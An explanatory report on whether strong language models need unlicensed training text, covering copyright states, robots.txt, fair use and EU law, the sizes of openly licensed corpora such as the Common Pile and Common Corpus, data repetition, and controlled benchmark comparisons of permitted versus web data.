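# Training AI models without unlicensed text, and what data licensing costs smaller and public developers

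## What unlicensed training text is, and the claim that strong models need it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, usually a word or part of a word. It gets most of its ability from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. During pretraining, developers run the model through a collection of documents and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. Modern collections hold trillions of tokens. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

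Developers take most of this text from the web. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, which are programs that download a page, then the pages it links to, and so on. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web snapshots. Developers then remove menus, adverts, spam and duplicates and split the remaining text into tokens, and none of these steps requires them to find out who wrote a page.

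Copyright applies to a piece of writing as soon as its author writes it down, without registration or a notice. Recipe blogs, product reviews and forum posts are therefore copyrighted by default, and hardly any of their authors have given a view on AI training. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes training on such text as routine, often without payment to the people who wrote it.

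### The legal states a text can be in

| State | What permission exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain | None needed, because no copyright applies | Reports by US federal employees; books published in the US before 1931 |
| Openly licensed | The owner lets anyone use, change and share the text for any purpose, on conditions such as naming the author | Wikipedia articles; code under the MIT licence |
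| Licensed by contract | The owner has agreed terms with a particular developer | A newspaper archive that a publisher opens to one AI company |
| Opted out | The owner has objected to AI use | A news site that blocks AI crawlers |
| Unlicensed | The developer uses copyrighted text without the owner's permission | Most blogs, shops and forums in a web crawl |

Permitted text is in the public domain, under an open licence or covered by a contract. "Unlicensed" means only that the developer has no permission to use the text. Whether the developer needed permission depends on the country, and sometimes on how a court rules. Text whose owner has opted out of training is also unlicensed if a developer uses it anyway.

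Kandpal and colleagues define "openly licensed" text using the Open Definition, a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation. It admits CC BY (credit the author) and CC BY-SA (credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms), but excludes Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation. Many authors chose an open licence long before language models existed, so they are very unlikely to have had training in mind, although the usual licence wording covers media and formats "now known or hereafter devised". Crediting the author is easy when a developer republishes the text but very hard when a model draws on it, because tracing an output back to particular documents is still a research problem.

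Licence labels on web text are often wrong. Someone who does not own a work may repost it under an open licence, which is known as licence laundering. A CC BY notice on a page may also apply to one photograph and not to the article around it. To deal with this, Kandpal and colleagues checked the thousand largest web domains in their collection by hand and kept only those whose whole content was under a Creative Commons licence.

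Dolma and FineWeb, two large web collections that many developers train on, carry an open licence called ODC-By, which covers the compilation but not the individual documents. The documents' authors keep their copyright and in most cases have not given permission. A model trained on an "open dataset" may therefore have learned almost entirely from unlicensed text.

### Robots.txt, and why obeying it is not a licence

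Robots.txt is a plain text file at the root of a website where the operator lists what crawlers may and may not fetch. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, trace it to a 1994 proposal by Martijn Koster, who wanted some order among the growing number of programs visiting websites. Each rule pairs the name of a crawler with a part of the site. For example, the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` tell OpenAI's crawler not to fetch anything on the site. A cooperative crawler fetches the file first and skips whatever it rules out, but the file cannot block a crawler that ignores it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a formal specification in 2022, but compliance is still voluntary.

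The file's legal force is unsettled. Chang and He argue that a company accepts a contract by its conduct when it sends a crawler to read the file and then takes the site's content. They concede that only litigation would make this certain, and other scholars they cite doubt that the file binds anyone.

Obeying robots.txt files does not give a developer a licence. If a site has no such file, or has one written years ago for search engines, that does not show whether the owner permits AI training. The person who runs the site often does not own the text on it, as with forum posts, guest articles and pirated copies. An author who blocks crawlers on their own site cannot block them on other sites that have reposted the work. A partial counter-argument comes from Chang and He, who read *Field v. Google*, a 2006 US case, as implying that a site owner who wants to rule out an implied licence should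 post an exclusion. But that case concerned a search engine's stored copies of pages, so it gives only weak support for an implied licence to train a model that can answer a reader's question without sending them to the page.

Opt-out-compliant text is the web text left after a developer removes sites that block AI crawlers. Most of it is thus unlicensed text from people who have not objected. According to Kandpal and colleagues, blocking rose sharply in mid-2023 as site owners learned what the crawlers were for.

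### Fair use, the EU exception and extended collective licences

In the United States, a developer sued for copyright infringement can plead fair use. Courts weigh four factors case by case: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in support of OpenAI in the New York Times' lawsuit against it, rests mainly on the first and last. The department argued that training copies an article to extract statistical patterns, not to inform a reader, and that the copying itself shows the public nothing that could replace the original. The Times disputes both points and says ChatGPT's outputs do compete with its journalism, as Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported.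 Two California trial judges accepted the defence for books in 2025. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld a ruling against a legal search startup, the first US appellate decision on the question according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In November 2026 the fair use question in the OpenAI cases was still before a New York judge, who had admitted 56 outside briefs according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). By the time a court rejects the defence, the developer has already built the model. If the defence succeeds, the developer owes nothing, even if the author objects.

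The European Union set its rule in a 2019 directive, before today's chatbots existed. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 4 requires member states to let anyone, including companies, copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them. Owners can reserve their rights, though for online material they must do so in a machine-readable way, and a developer then needs a licence for that text. Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural heritage institutions a separate exception for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of, so a university may have more room than a company. Lawyers have argued about whether "mining" includes training a chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) addresses this question in a Hungarian publisher's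 case against Google. An Advocate General advises the EU's Court of Justice, which need not follow the advice. Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical in that case. His provisional analysis found that training does involve copying, but that applying the exception to it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms their owners.

Extended collective licensing is a way to get permission for many works at once. The Nordic countries introduced it in the early 1960s, at first for broadcasting. A collecting society, which manages its members' rights, negotiates a single agreement with a user. If the society represents enough of the authors in its field, the law extends the agreement to similar works by authors who never joined, and they have a right to equal treatment. The method differs from a compulsory licence, which owners cannot refuse, because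 the price is negotiated and any author can withdraw their works. Article 12 of the same EU directive allows member states to use it where asking owners one by one would be impractical, but only within their own territory. For a model developer, one such agreement could license a country's newspapers or books. However, it requires a society that represents enough of the authors, and no society does so for the web at large.

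### The claim, and what it leaves out

The best-known statement that models need unlicensed text came from OpenAI. In 2023 a committee of the UK House of Lords asked AI companies what options existed for building models "without using copyrighted data". In *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated 5 December 2023 and published the following month, OpenAI replied that because copyright covers virtually every sort of human expression, it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that training only on public domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might make an interesting experiment, but would not yield systems that meet the needs of today's citizens.

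OpenAI's statement to the House of Lords is about copyrighted text, and it does not follow that models need unlicensed text. Wikipedia is under copyright, but its licence lets anyone train on it. A newspaper archive that a developer has paid for is also under copyright, and OpenAI listed licensed information among its three main sources of training data. The only alternative it considered was century-old material, ignoring modern text released under open licences. Its list of copyrighted material even included government documents, although writing by US federal employees is in the public domain. Few people would dispute that a good model needs some copyrighted text. People disagree about whether it needs text whose owners have not agreed to its use, and OpenAI did not argue in its evidence that it does.

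OpenAI later emphasized other arguments. In March 2025 it told the White House that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over", as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy* (2025). This argument about falling behind a rival can hold even if a good model can be trained without unlicensed text. By late 2026 the company's main public account of the litigation, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, defended training on publicly available data as lawful and widely beneficial, but did not repeat the claim that training without unlicensed text was impossible. In Britain, the Lords committee that had taken the 2023 evidence questioned the industry's case for a new copyright exception in March 2026, as Computer Weekly's *House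 of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse* reported. By then the government had dropped its preference for a broad exception with an opt-out.

Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025) that licences cannot supply the amount of text leading models use. He contends that few owners control enough text to be worth a negotiation, and that any single book or post adds so little to a model that there is no sensible price to negotiate. Even the large owners have too little text. Sag and Peter Yu calculate that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. This shows that a few newspaper deals could not replace the web, but the calculation compares one training set with one newspaper's yearly output. It leaves out the newspaper's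 archive, every other publisher, and all the text that needs no negotiation.

Put together, the claim that strong models need unlicensed text contains three claims that evidence can test separately:

1. **Amount.** There is too little permitted text.
2. **Kind.** Permitted text is of the wrong sort, with too many patents and court opinions, say, and too little everyday or recent prose.
3. **Cost.** Licensing the rest would be too expensive or take too many negotiations.

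The claim that strong models need unlicensed text holds only if licences are unaffordable and permitted text is also too scarce or too limited in kind. If permitted text is plentiful and varied enough, the price of licences hardly matters. If it isn't, a developer who can afford licences could still buy the missing text. Counting documents can settle much of the dispute over amount, and training two models that differ only in their data provides evidence about kind. Cost is harder to settle because it depends on who is buying. The U.S. Department of Justice told the New York court that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, but in a footnote to the same filing it took no position on whether a licensing regime would be feasible. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people even low wages for writing the pretraining text would cost billions of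 dollars.

"Need" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no good model is possible without unlicensed text, or that a model trained without it will be somewhat worse than a rival of the same size and training budget. OpenAI's 2023 statement was about the leading models of that year, which much smaller models have since overtaken. Sag's claim is about whatever is at the cutting edge, and Sag holds that weak small models are no evidence of what cutting-edge models need.

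### How a benchmark measures strength

Most of the evidence on how the kind of training text affects models comes from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. A model fresh from pretraining is poor at following instructions, so evaluators rarely ask it to write out an answer. Instead, they calculate the probability the model gives each answer option as a continuation of the question, and mark the model correct if the right option has the highest probability. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

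Three benchmarks are common in this field. MMLU has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and mainly measures knowledge. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, has an easy and a hard set of school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. HellaSwag gives the start of a short description, often of an everyday activity, and four possible endings, three of them machine-written and chosen to fool language models. Its passages come from video captions and how-to articles, so it is useful for testing whether permitted text is the wrong kind of training text. A model trained on patents, statutes and scientific papers might do well on MMLU and badly on HellaSwag.

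Small differences in score on these tests mean little. The hard ARC set has 1,172 test questions, so a model scoring around 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and a one-point lead may be luck. The best models of 2026 are also close to the maximum score on all three tests, so the tests are most informative about small models and early stages of training. Equal scores from two small models are good evidence that their training data were about equally useful at that size, but much weaker evidence about the models Sag has in mind, which cost a hundred times as much to train.

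## How much permitted text exists, and how much models consume

Several groups have now collected permitted text, and the largest collections hold about two trillion tokens each. Developers who publish a figure for their recent open-weight models report training on 14 to 36 trillion. How much that gap matters depends mostly on how much of the text remains after cleaning and how many times a model can usefully train on it.

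### How the Common Pile came together

The Common Pile v0.1, which Kandpal and colleagues gathered in late 2024, holds about 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. The team included a source only if its licence met the Open Definition and they were confident that the rights holder had chosen that licence. Openly licensed code from GitHub makes up 63% of the raw total, and US patents and applications going back to 1782 make up another 13%. The rest includes more than six million research papers, 6.7 million US court decisions, British parliamentary debates, Wikipedia, and scans of old books. It also includes some conversation, from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, GitHub discussion threads, and two decades of chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system.

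The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots, about half of those in existence, for web pages that mention a CC BY or CC BY-SA licence or CC0, a notice that gives up copyright. The search picked up pages that are only partly under an open licence, and just 537 of the thousand largest domains passed the team's hand check. It also missed many sites that show their licence as an image badge. About 260 million pages got through across the snapshots, but Common Crawl revisits the same sites. After the team removed duplicates, non-English pages and noise, 6.9 million pages remained, or roughly 15 billion tokens.

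That is a tiny share of the web, since *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at probably more than 100 trillion tokens. But the team that counted the 15 billion did not check any domain below the top thousand, so the web probably contains far more openly licensed text. Finding the rest would take either a lot of manual checking or a better automatic way to read licences. Software struggles with notices such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms" or "All rights reserved / CC-BY", two examples that Kandpal and colleagues give of what people write.

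### Licence laundering and the sources in dispute

To avoid licence laundering, in which someone releases a work under an open licence without the right to do so, Kandpal and colleagues left out some sources that other collections use. One was OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works whose licence records are sometimes wrong. Another was YouTube Commons, a set of transcripts from videos that their uploaders had marked CC BY, though anyone can upload somebody else's programme and choose that setting. Instead, the team hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos with speech recognition software. They also removed archived wikis that were collections of song lyrics.

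Other groups have been less strict. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection by Pleias, a French AI company, that takes most of its scientific text from OpenAlex and includes transcripts of about two million YouTube videos. The scientific text comes to 281 billion tokens, 14% of the collection. Some of it is probably mislabelled, though nobody has measured how much.

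The same disagreement arises with the German Commons, a German-language collection. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, accept both OpenAlex and YouTube Commons, and they trust the licences stated by established providers such as national libraries without auditing them. They concede that this risks misattribution but defend it because open German text is scarce. Even so, they kept only 70 billion of the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus after applying their own licensing and quality rules.

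KL3M, a collection by a group of legal technology researchers, is at the strict end. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) sets out a formal protocol for deciding whether a document can safely be included. KL3M excludes CC BY-SA text, and therefore Wikipedia, because the licence requires adaptations to carry the same licence. The collection gives developers over a trillion tokens at very low legal risk, but the text is almost entirely government documents.

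Being strict about licenses lowers the risk of including unlicensed text but doesn't eliminate it. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that some has probably slipped into the Common Pile, for instance where a US government report quotes a book still in copyright.

### The other large collections

Common Corpus is the largest of these collections by token count. Langlais and colleagues count 1,998,647,168,282 tokens, almost exactly the total that Pleias' *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024) announced when the corpus was first released. Old books, newspapers and periodicals make up 44% of the tokens, government, legal and financial documents 20%, and code and scientific papers 14% each. Wikipedia, StackExchange and the video transcripts together make up less than 4%. The rest comes from Wikidata, a database of facts that Pleias and Wikimedia's German branch turned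 into plain statements, such as where a person was born.

About 48% of the tokens are English. French comes second with 14%, followed by German and Spanish. Latin is fifth with 36 billion tokens, ahead of Italian. Its rank reflects the sources of permitted text, which covers library and government collections well but includes little of what people have written online since about 2000.

Langlais and colleagues also found that Common Corpus hardly overlaps with ordinary web collections. Among the thousand largest domains in FineWeb, they matched less than 2% of pages. Much open text is in PDF files in institutional archives, while crawlers mostly fetch web pages. They call this the "open data paradox" and argue that much open text is still uncollected. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*. They gathered 36 billion Dutch tokens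 that no other training collection contained, compared with 8 billion Dutch tokens in Common Corpus.

Langlais and colleagues put KL3M at 1.2 trillion tokens, and Gienapp and colleagues put it at 1.35 trillion. Bucerius Law School, the institution of one of KL3M's creators, gives over 1.3 trillion tokens in 132 million documents in its *KL3M Dataset Paper Release*. The creators also offer a curated snapshot of 580 billion tokens for large-scale training.

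The German Commons holds 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. Newspapers, some dating back to 1671, account for 47%, and cultural works, mostly books out of copyright, for 35%. German Wikipedia adds less than three billion tokens. The total is well above the token count for the German part of Common Corpus, but the two groups used different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Gienapp and colleagues used the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which handles German badly. Langlais and colleagues measured it at 2.66 tokens per German word, against 1.85 for their own. At 2.66 tokens per word, the German Commons contains about 58 billion words, and Common Corpus has 57 billion words of German. The conversion is rough, since the measurement used modern sentences and most of the collection is old print. Still, token counts from different groups can differ by about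 40% for the same text, especially outside English.

Digitised library books are the biggest recent addition. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) covers the 1,075,899 volumes that Harvard Library scanned with Google from 2006 onwards, about 250 billion tokens. The public release contains 983,004 of them, with 242 billion tokens. *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaned edition, which has 217 billion tokens after the removal of duplicate page scans, running headers and page numbers. The books are in about 250 languages, and a developer who kept only the English would discard half.

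For most languages the amounts are much smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish text published before 1918, has 3.1 billion words and a record of the legal basis for each document. Common Corpus, which includes material from every period, has about five billion words of Polish. A developer training a Polish model only on permitted text would have to rely mainly on text in other languages.

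### What is left after cleaning

Headline dataset sizes are measured before filtering. Kandpal and colleagues cut the Common Pile from 7,558 gigabytes to 1,838 when they filtered it to train their Comma models. Code shrank the most, from 4,775 gigabytes to 260, because the team kept only educational and well-documented files in selected programming languages. Unofficial wiki archives fell from 438 gigabytes to 14. The team's figures imply four bytes per token, so filtering reduced the Common Pile from about 1.9 trillion tokens to 460 billion.

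| Collection | Headline size (tokens) | After cleaning or selection |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | About 1.9 trillion | 0.46 trillion, the text behind the Comma models |
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion | About 1 trillion, the filtered subset Pleias used for its smallest model |
| KL3M | 1.2 to 1.35 trillion | 0.58 trillion, the curated snapshot |
| Harvard library books | 0.24 trillion | 0.22 trillion in all languages |
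| German Commons | 0.15 trillion | Already cleaned |

The right-hand column adds up to about 2.4 trillion tokens. The true total is lower because the collections overlap. The German Commons began as a subset of Common Corpus, and both large general collections contain Wikipedia, StackExchange and code from the same GitHub archive. The left-hand column adds up to less than six trillion, even with every overlap counted twice.

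Narrower requirements reduce the supply further. For *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the Harvard books yielded 53 billion tokens of pre-1913 English text with few scanning errors, a bit over a fifth of the collection.

Cleaned text also varies in how much a model learns from it. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each source separately and tested it to find out which sources were most useful. Size was a poor guide to quality. Patents were 36% of the cleaned text, but the team put only a quarter of them into the training mixture. The team rated 19 sources highly or assumed they were good, including scientific papers, StackExchange and Wikipedia, and the model trained on the mixture read each of these six times. By their figures, those 19 sources hold about 123 billion tokens and supplied almost three quarters of a training run of one trillion tokens. For a developer working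 in English, the supply of clean, useful permitted text may be closer to 123 billion tokens than to two trillion.

### What models consume

GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Langlais and colleagues give a range of 14 to 36 trillion for DeepSeek v3, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, which date from around the start of 2025 and were the latest models with public documentation. Even small versions of Qwen 3, such as the one with eight billion parameters, were trained on 36 trillion tokens. Companies do not usually publish these totals for frontier models, so it is unknown how much text the strongest models of 2026 were trained on.

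By these figures, permitted text would have been ample for GPT-3 and for the 2023 models that trained on one or two trillion tokens, but it is far less than developers now typically use. Common Corpus holds about one-eighteenth as many tokens as Qwen 3 trained on.

Developers, however, use far more text than a model needs. According to Langlais and colleagues, the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 600 million parameters, was trained on 3,000 times more text than the "Chinchilla" estimate would recommend. That estimate comes from a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more text. The usual rule of thumb drawn from it is 20 tokens per parameter, or two trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion parameters. Developers exceed it because a small model is cheap to run and extra training keeps improving it, though ever more slowly. A developer limited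 to permitted text can therefore still train a decent model, but is at a disadvantage against a rival who can keep adding fresh text. Langlais and colleagues judge that Common Corpus on its own is big enough only for small models.

Supply has also grown more slowly than demand. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, so the amount of openly licensed text roughly doubled in five years. Kandpal and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that language models' training sets were doubling every seven months. Nobody could sustain that pace for long, but it explains why a collection that looked enormous in 2020 came to look small.

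### Training several times on the same text

Developers routinely train on the same text more than once, which stretches a limited collection. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), for instance, documents an "epoch multiplier" for every source, which is the number of full passes, or epochs, that training makes through it.

The standard study of the subject is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained models of up to nine billion parameters on as many as 900 billion tokens while varying how much of the text was repeated. Up to about four passes, the models predicted text almost as well as models that had seen the same number of tokens without repeats. After that the benefit of each further pass shrank, and eventually it disappeared. They fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated collection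 is worth:

*worth in fresh tokens = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))]*

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, and 15.4 is a constant estimated from the paper's experiments. With no repeats, the text counts as exactly U tokens. Each extra pass adds a little less than the one before, and the total cannot exceed 16.4 times U.

Common Corpus contains two trillion tokens. Four passes make a training run of eight trillion tokens, equivalent by the formula to about 7.5 trillion fresh ones. That is a fifth of what Qwen 3 used and about half of the 14 trillion at the bottom of the current range. A developer with only Common Corpus would need 18 passes to match Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens, and by the formula those passes would be equivalent to roughly 23 trillion fresh tokens, nearly two thirds of Qwen 3's total.

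There is good reason to distrust that last figure. Eighteen passes over two trillion tokens is a run 40 times longer than the longest in the study. The formula also treats all text as equally useful, so it ignores the effect of cleaning. Cleaning cuts Common Corpus to about one trillion tokens, and four passes over those give four trillion. Kandpal and colleagues also cite evidence that excessive duplication in training data harms a model and makes it more likely to memorise passages, which could create copyright problems.

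Common Corpus has 969 billion English tokens before cleaning. A developer who wanted only English and trained on them four times would use 3.9 trillion tokens, about a ninth of Qwen 3's total. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Qwen 3's total includes other languages, and models can transfer some of what they learn between languages.

The Comma models show what happens when permitted text runs out. The first was trained on one trillion tokens, with no source repeated more than six times in the main mixture. The second was trained on two trillion tokens by going through the same mixture twice, which brought some sources to 16 passes. By the formula, 16 passes over a source are equivalent to one pass over 10 to 11 times as much unique text. Kandpal and colleagues say the longer run was probably not the best use of two trillion tokens, and that a mixture designed for that length would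 do better. Such a mixture would have to use more text from sources they had rated lower, such as patents.

### The closing of the crawlable web

Opt-out-compliant text is far more plentiful than permitted text, but website owners have been withdrawing it. The best-known measurements come from *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which tracked the websites behind C4, a cleaned copy of part of Common Crawl that Google researchers built. Langlais and colleagues report that the audit found about 5% of C4's tokens had become fully off limits to crawlers within a year, and that 45% of the tokens came from sites whose terms of service restrict crawling.

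The 5% figure counts text restricted by robots.txt, and the 45% figure counts text restricted by terms of service. A crawler can obey robots.txt automatically, but a person has to read terms of service, and Kandpal and colleagues note that the audit often found the two in conflict on the same site. A developer who honours only robots.txt gives up little text, while one who also honours terms of service gives up nearly half. The 5% figure understates the loss, because the blocked tokens came disproportionately from the best-maintained sites. Both percentages are more than two years old, and since blocking was rising quickly at the time of the audit, they are more likely to be too low than too high for late 2026.

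Common Crawl's older snapshots still contain pages whose owners have since blocked crawlers. Whether developers should remove those pages is a policy question that robots.txt does not settle. Blocking reduces the supply of new text, so a model that respects opt-outs will tend to know less about recent events than about older ones.

Openly licensed text is getting harder to collect, even though its owners have already given permission. Langlais and colleagues describe projects devoted to sharing knowledge that have put up defences against AI crawlers, which also inconvenience ordinary readers. StackExchange, whose users publish under CC BY-SA, stopped posting complete copies of its content to the Internet Archive in July 2024. Logged-in users can now download each site's data separately, but many older questions are missing, and sites that have closed cannot be downloaded at all. To get a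 full set, Kandpal and colleagues had to combine the last official release with copies that volunteers had uploaded. StackExchange supplied 13% of the first Comma model's training tokens, more than their entire web crawl did.

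## Experiments that change only the training data

Counts of permitted text do not measure how much a model learns from it. A model may learn less from a token of a patent than from a token of a gardening blog. Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of the training text, because developers also choose different sizes, architectures, tokenizers and training lengths, all of which affect the scores.

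In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) give an example of how large these effects can be. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of C4, Google's cleaned web collection, and it averaged 54.8% over 11 benchmarks. A Hugging Face model of the same size, trained on 350 billion tokens of C4, averaged 50.6%. Since the weaker model was trained on more of the same collection, the four-point difference came from the details of the design and the training recipe.

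A controlled experiment removes such differences by fixing the architecture, tokenizer, training recipe and number of tokens. Researchers train one model on each dataset and give all the models the same tests. Any difference in the scores then comes from the data, apart from chance effects of the random starting parameters and the order of the documents. This is the strictest form of matched-budget comparison and the cleanest test of whether permitted text is the wrong kind of text for training.

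Even so, changing only the training data does not isolate the effect of the licence. Datasets also differ in their subjects and in how well they were filtered, and these differences matter a great deal even between datasets with the same legal status. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports scores for two models of eight billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens of unlicensed web text. The model trained on DCLM, a filtered version of Common Crawl, scored 53.4% on MMLU, while the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, scored 42.9%. If a model trained on permitted text trailed one trained on web text by ten points, the cause might therefore be poorer filtering rather than anything inherent in permitted text.

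### Permitted text against web text

Before training their larger Comma models, Kandpal and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of this kind. They compared the mixture prepared for those models, a filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile, with six other datasets. Three were meant to contain only permitted text: Common Corpus, KL3M and the Open License Corpus, an earlier and much smaller collection. The other three contain unlicensed text: the Pile, a 2020 collection with almost as many kinds of source as the Common Pile; OSCAR, a lightly filtered web crawl; and FineWeb, a carefully filtered one.

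Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens. The team followed FineWeb's published recipe but changed one setting because this slightly improved results, possibly because of repetition in their own data. The modified recipe may therefore slightly favour the Comma mixture.

They tested the models on ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and four other multiple-choice benchmarks. PIQA covers choosing which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal, CommonsenseQA covers ordinary objects and situations, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and SocialIQA covers how people behave towards one another. The scores below are percentages.

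| Training data | Average | MMLU | ARC | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 43.7 | 29.1 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 40.3 |
| OSCAR | 40.9 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 30.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 39.7 |
| Comma mixture | 40.8 | 29.5 | 38.0 | 32.4 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 |
| The Pile | 39.6 | 27.8 | 37.0 | 28.6 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 38.2 |
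| Common Corpus | 37.6 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 37.7 |
| Open License Corpus | 37.3 | 27.5 | 33.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 38.5 |
| KL3M | 36.2 | 26.3 | 31.8 | 28.4 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 38.0 |

Kandpal and colleagues reported these averages. They are one to two points higher than the plain mean of the seven scores, but the datasets rank in the same order either way.

The Comma mixture beat the other three permitted collections on every test. Its average score was 3.2 points above Common Corpus's and 2.9 points below FineWeb's. The choice and weighting of sources therefore affected scores about as much as switching from the best permitted data to the best web data.

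On the two knowledge tests, the Comma mixture tied with FineWeb on ARC and led by 0.4 points on MMLU. Kandpal and colleagues attribute these results to the large amount of scientific and scholarly text in the Common Pile. The MMLU lead is weak evidence that the Comma mixture is better, because the standard error is roughly 0.4 points and every model in the table scored less than five points above guessing.

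The Comma mixture did much worse on tests of everyday knowledge. It trailed FineWeb by 8.3 points on HellaSwag, 7.6 on PIQA and 4.0 on CommonsenseQA. It also trailed OSCAR on all three, though by less than a point on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues write that the Pile also beat their mixture on all three tests, but their own table shows the Comma mixture four points ahead of the Pile on HellaSwag. They suspect that the Common Pile has too little relevant text, citing evidence that HellaSwag scores depend mostly on personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. Very few such pages are openly licensed, because the people who write them seldom think about licences.

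Two features of the Comma mixture complicate the comparison. It was the only dataset to which the makers had deliberately added question-and-answer sets, which might have given the model trained on it practice at test formats. A model trained without those sets averaged 40.0% instead of 40.8%, with the largest loss on HellaSwag. About 13% of the mixture is code, which may have lowered the model's average because none of the seven tests involves code.

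The experiment tests how the kind of training data affects a model, but not how the amount does. Each model trained on 28 billion tokens, about 6% of the cleaned Common Pile, so no source came close to running out.

### A longer test, and a mixture that nearly caught up

Nezhurina and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with ten times as many tokens. They trained models of four sizes, from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of nine datasets, using 300 billion tokens per model. Three of the datasets consist mainly of permitted text: the Comma mixture, the English part of Common Corpus, and MixtureVitae. The table gives the largest models' scores in percent.

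| Training data | Average of 11 tests | ARC (hard) | ARC (easy) | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 57 | 48 | 77 | 67 | 77 | 26 | 21 |
| MixtureVitae | 56 | 41 | 72 | 55 | 71 | 39 | 49 |
| Comma mixture | 50 | 36 | 63 | 53 | 71 | 27 | 21 |
| Common Corpus (English) | 47 | 32 | 61 | 45 | 66 | 25 | 19 |

Here the Comma mixture had no advantage in science. It trailed FineWeb-Edu by 12 points on the hard ARC questions, far outside the margin of error. One reason is that FineWeb-Edu consists of pages selected for educational value, while the earlier test used plain FineWeb. The length of training probably contributed too. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that the gaps between datasets widen as models grow. At every size, the Comma mixture and Common Corpus scored below all the curated datasets with mixed or unspecified licences.

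Results also varied widely among the unlicensed datasets. When the team extended the three strongest 1.7-billion-parameter runs to a trillion tokens, the model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, a filtered web collection with some instruction-like material, averaged 67%, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu averaged 60%. That seven-point gap is as large as the one between FineWeb-Edu and the Comma mixture at 300 billion tokens.

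Models trained on MixtureVitae scored within a point of models trained on FineWeb-Edu. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 211 billion tokens that starts with permissively licensed and public domain text and adds a large share of worked problems, instructions and step-by-step reasoning. Language models wrote much of the added material. The team used only models with permissive licences, and prompted them only with permissively licensed or public domain material.

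Nguyen and colleagues apply a looser licensing standard than the Common Pile's. They keep material from government websites that has no explicit licence, arguing that using it would be fair use. They find other web pages by searching for licence phrases, but Kandpal and colleagues would not accept the results of such a search without checking each large site by hand. MixtureVitae therefore probably contains some unlicensed text, though much less than an ordinary web crawl.

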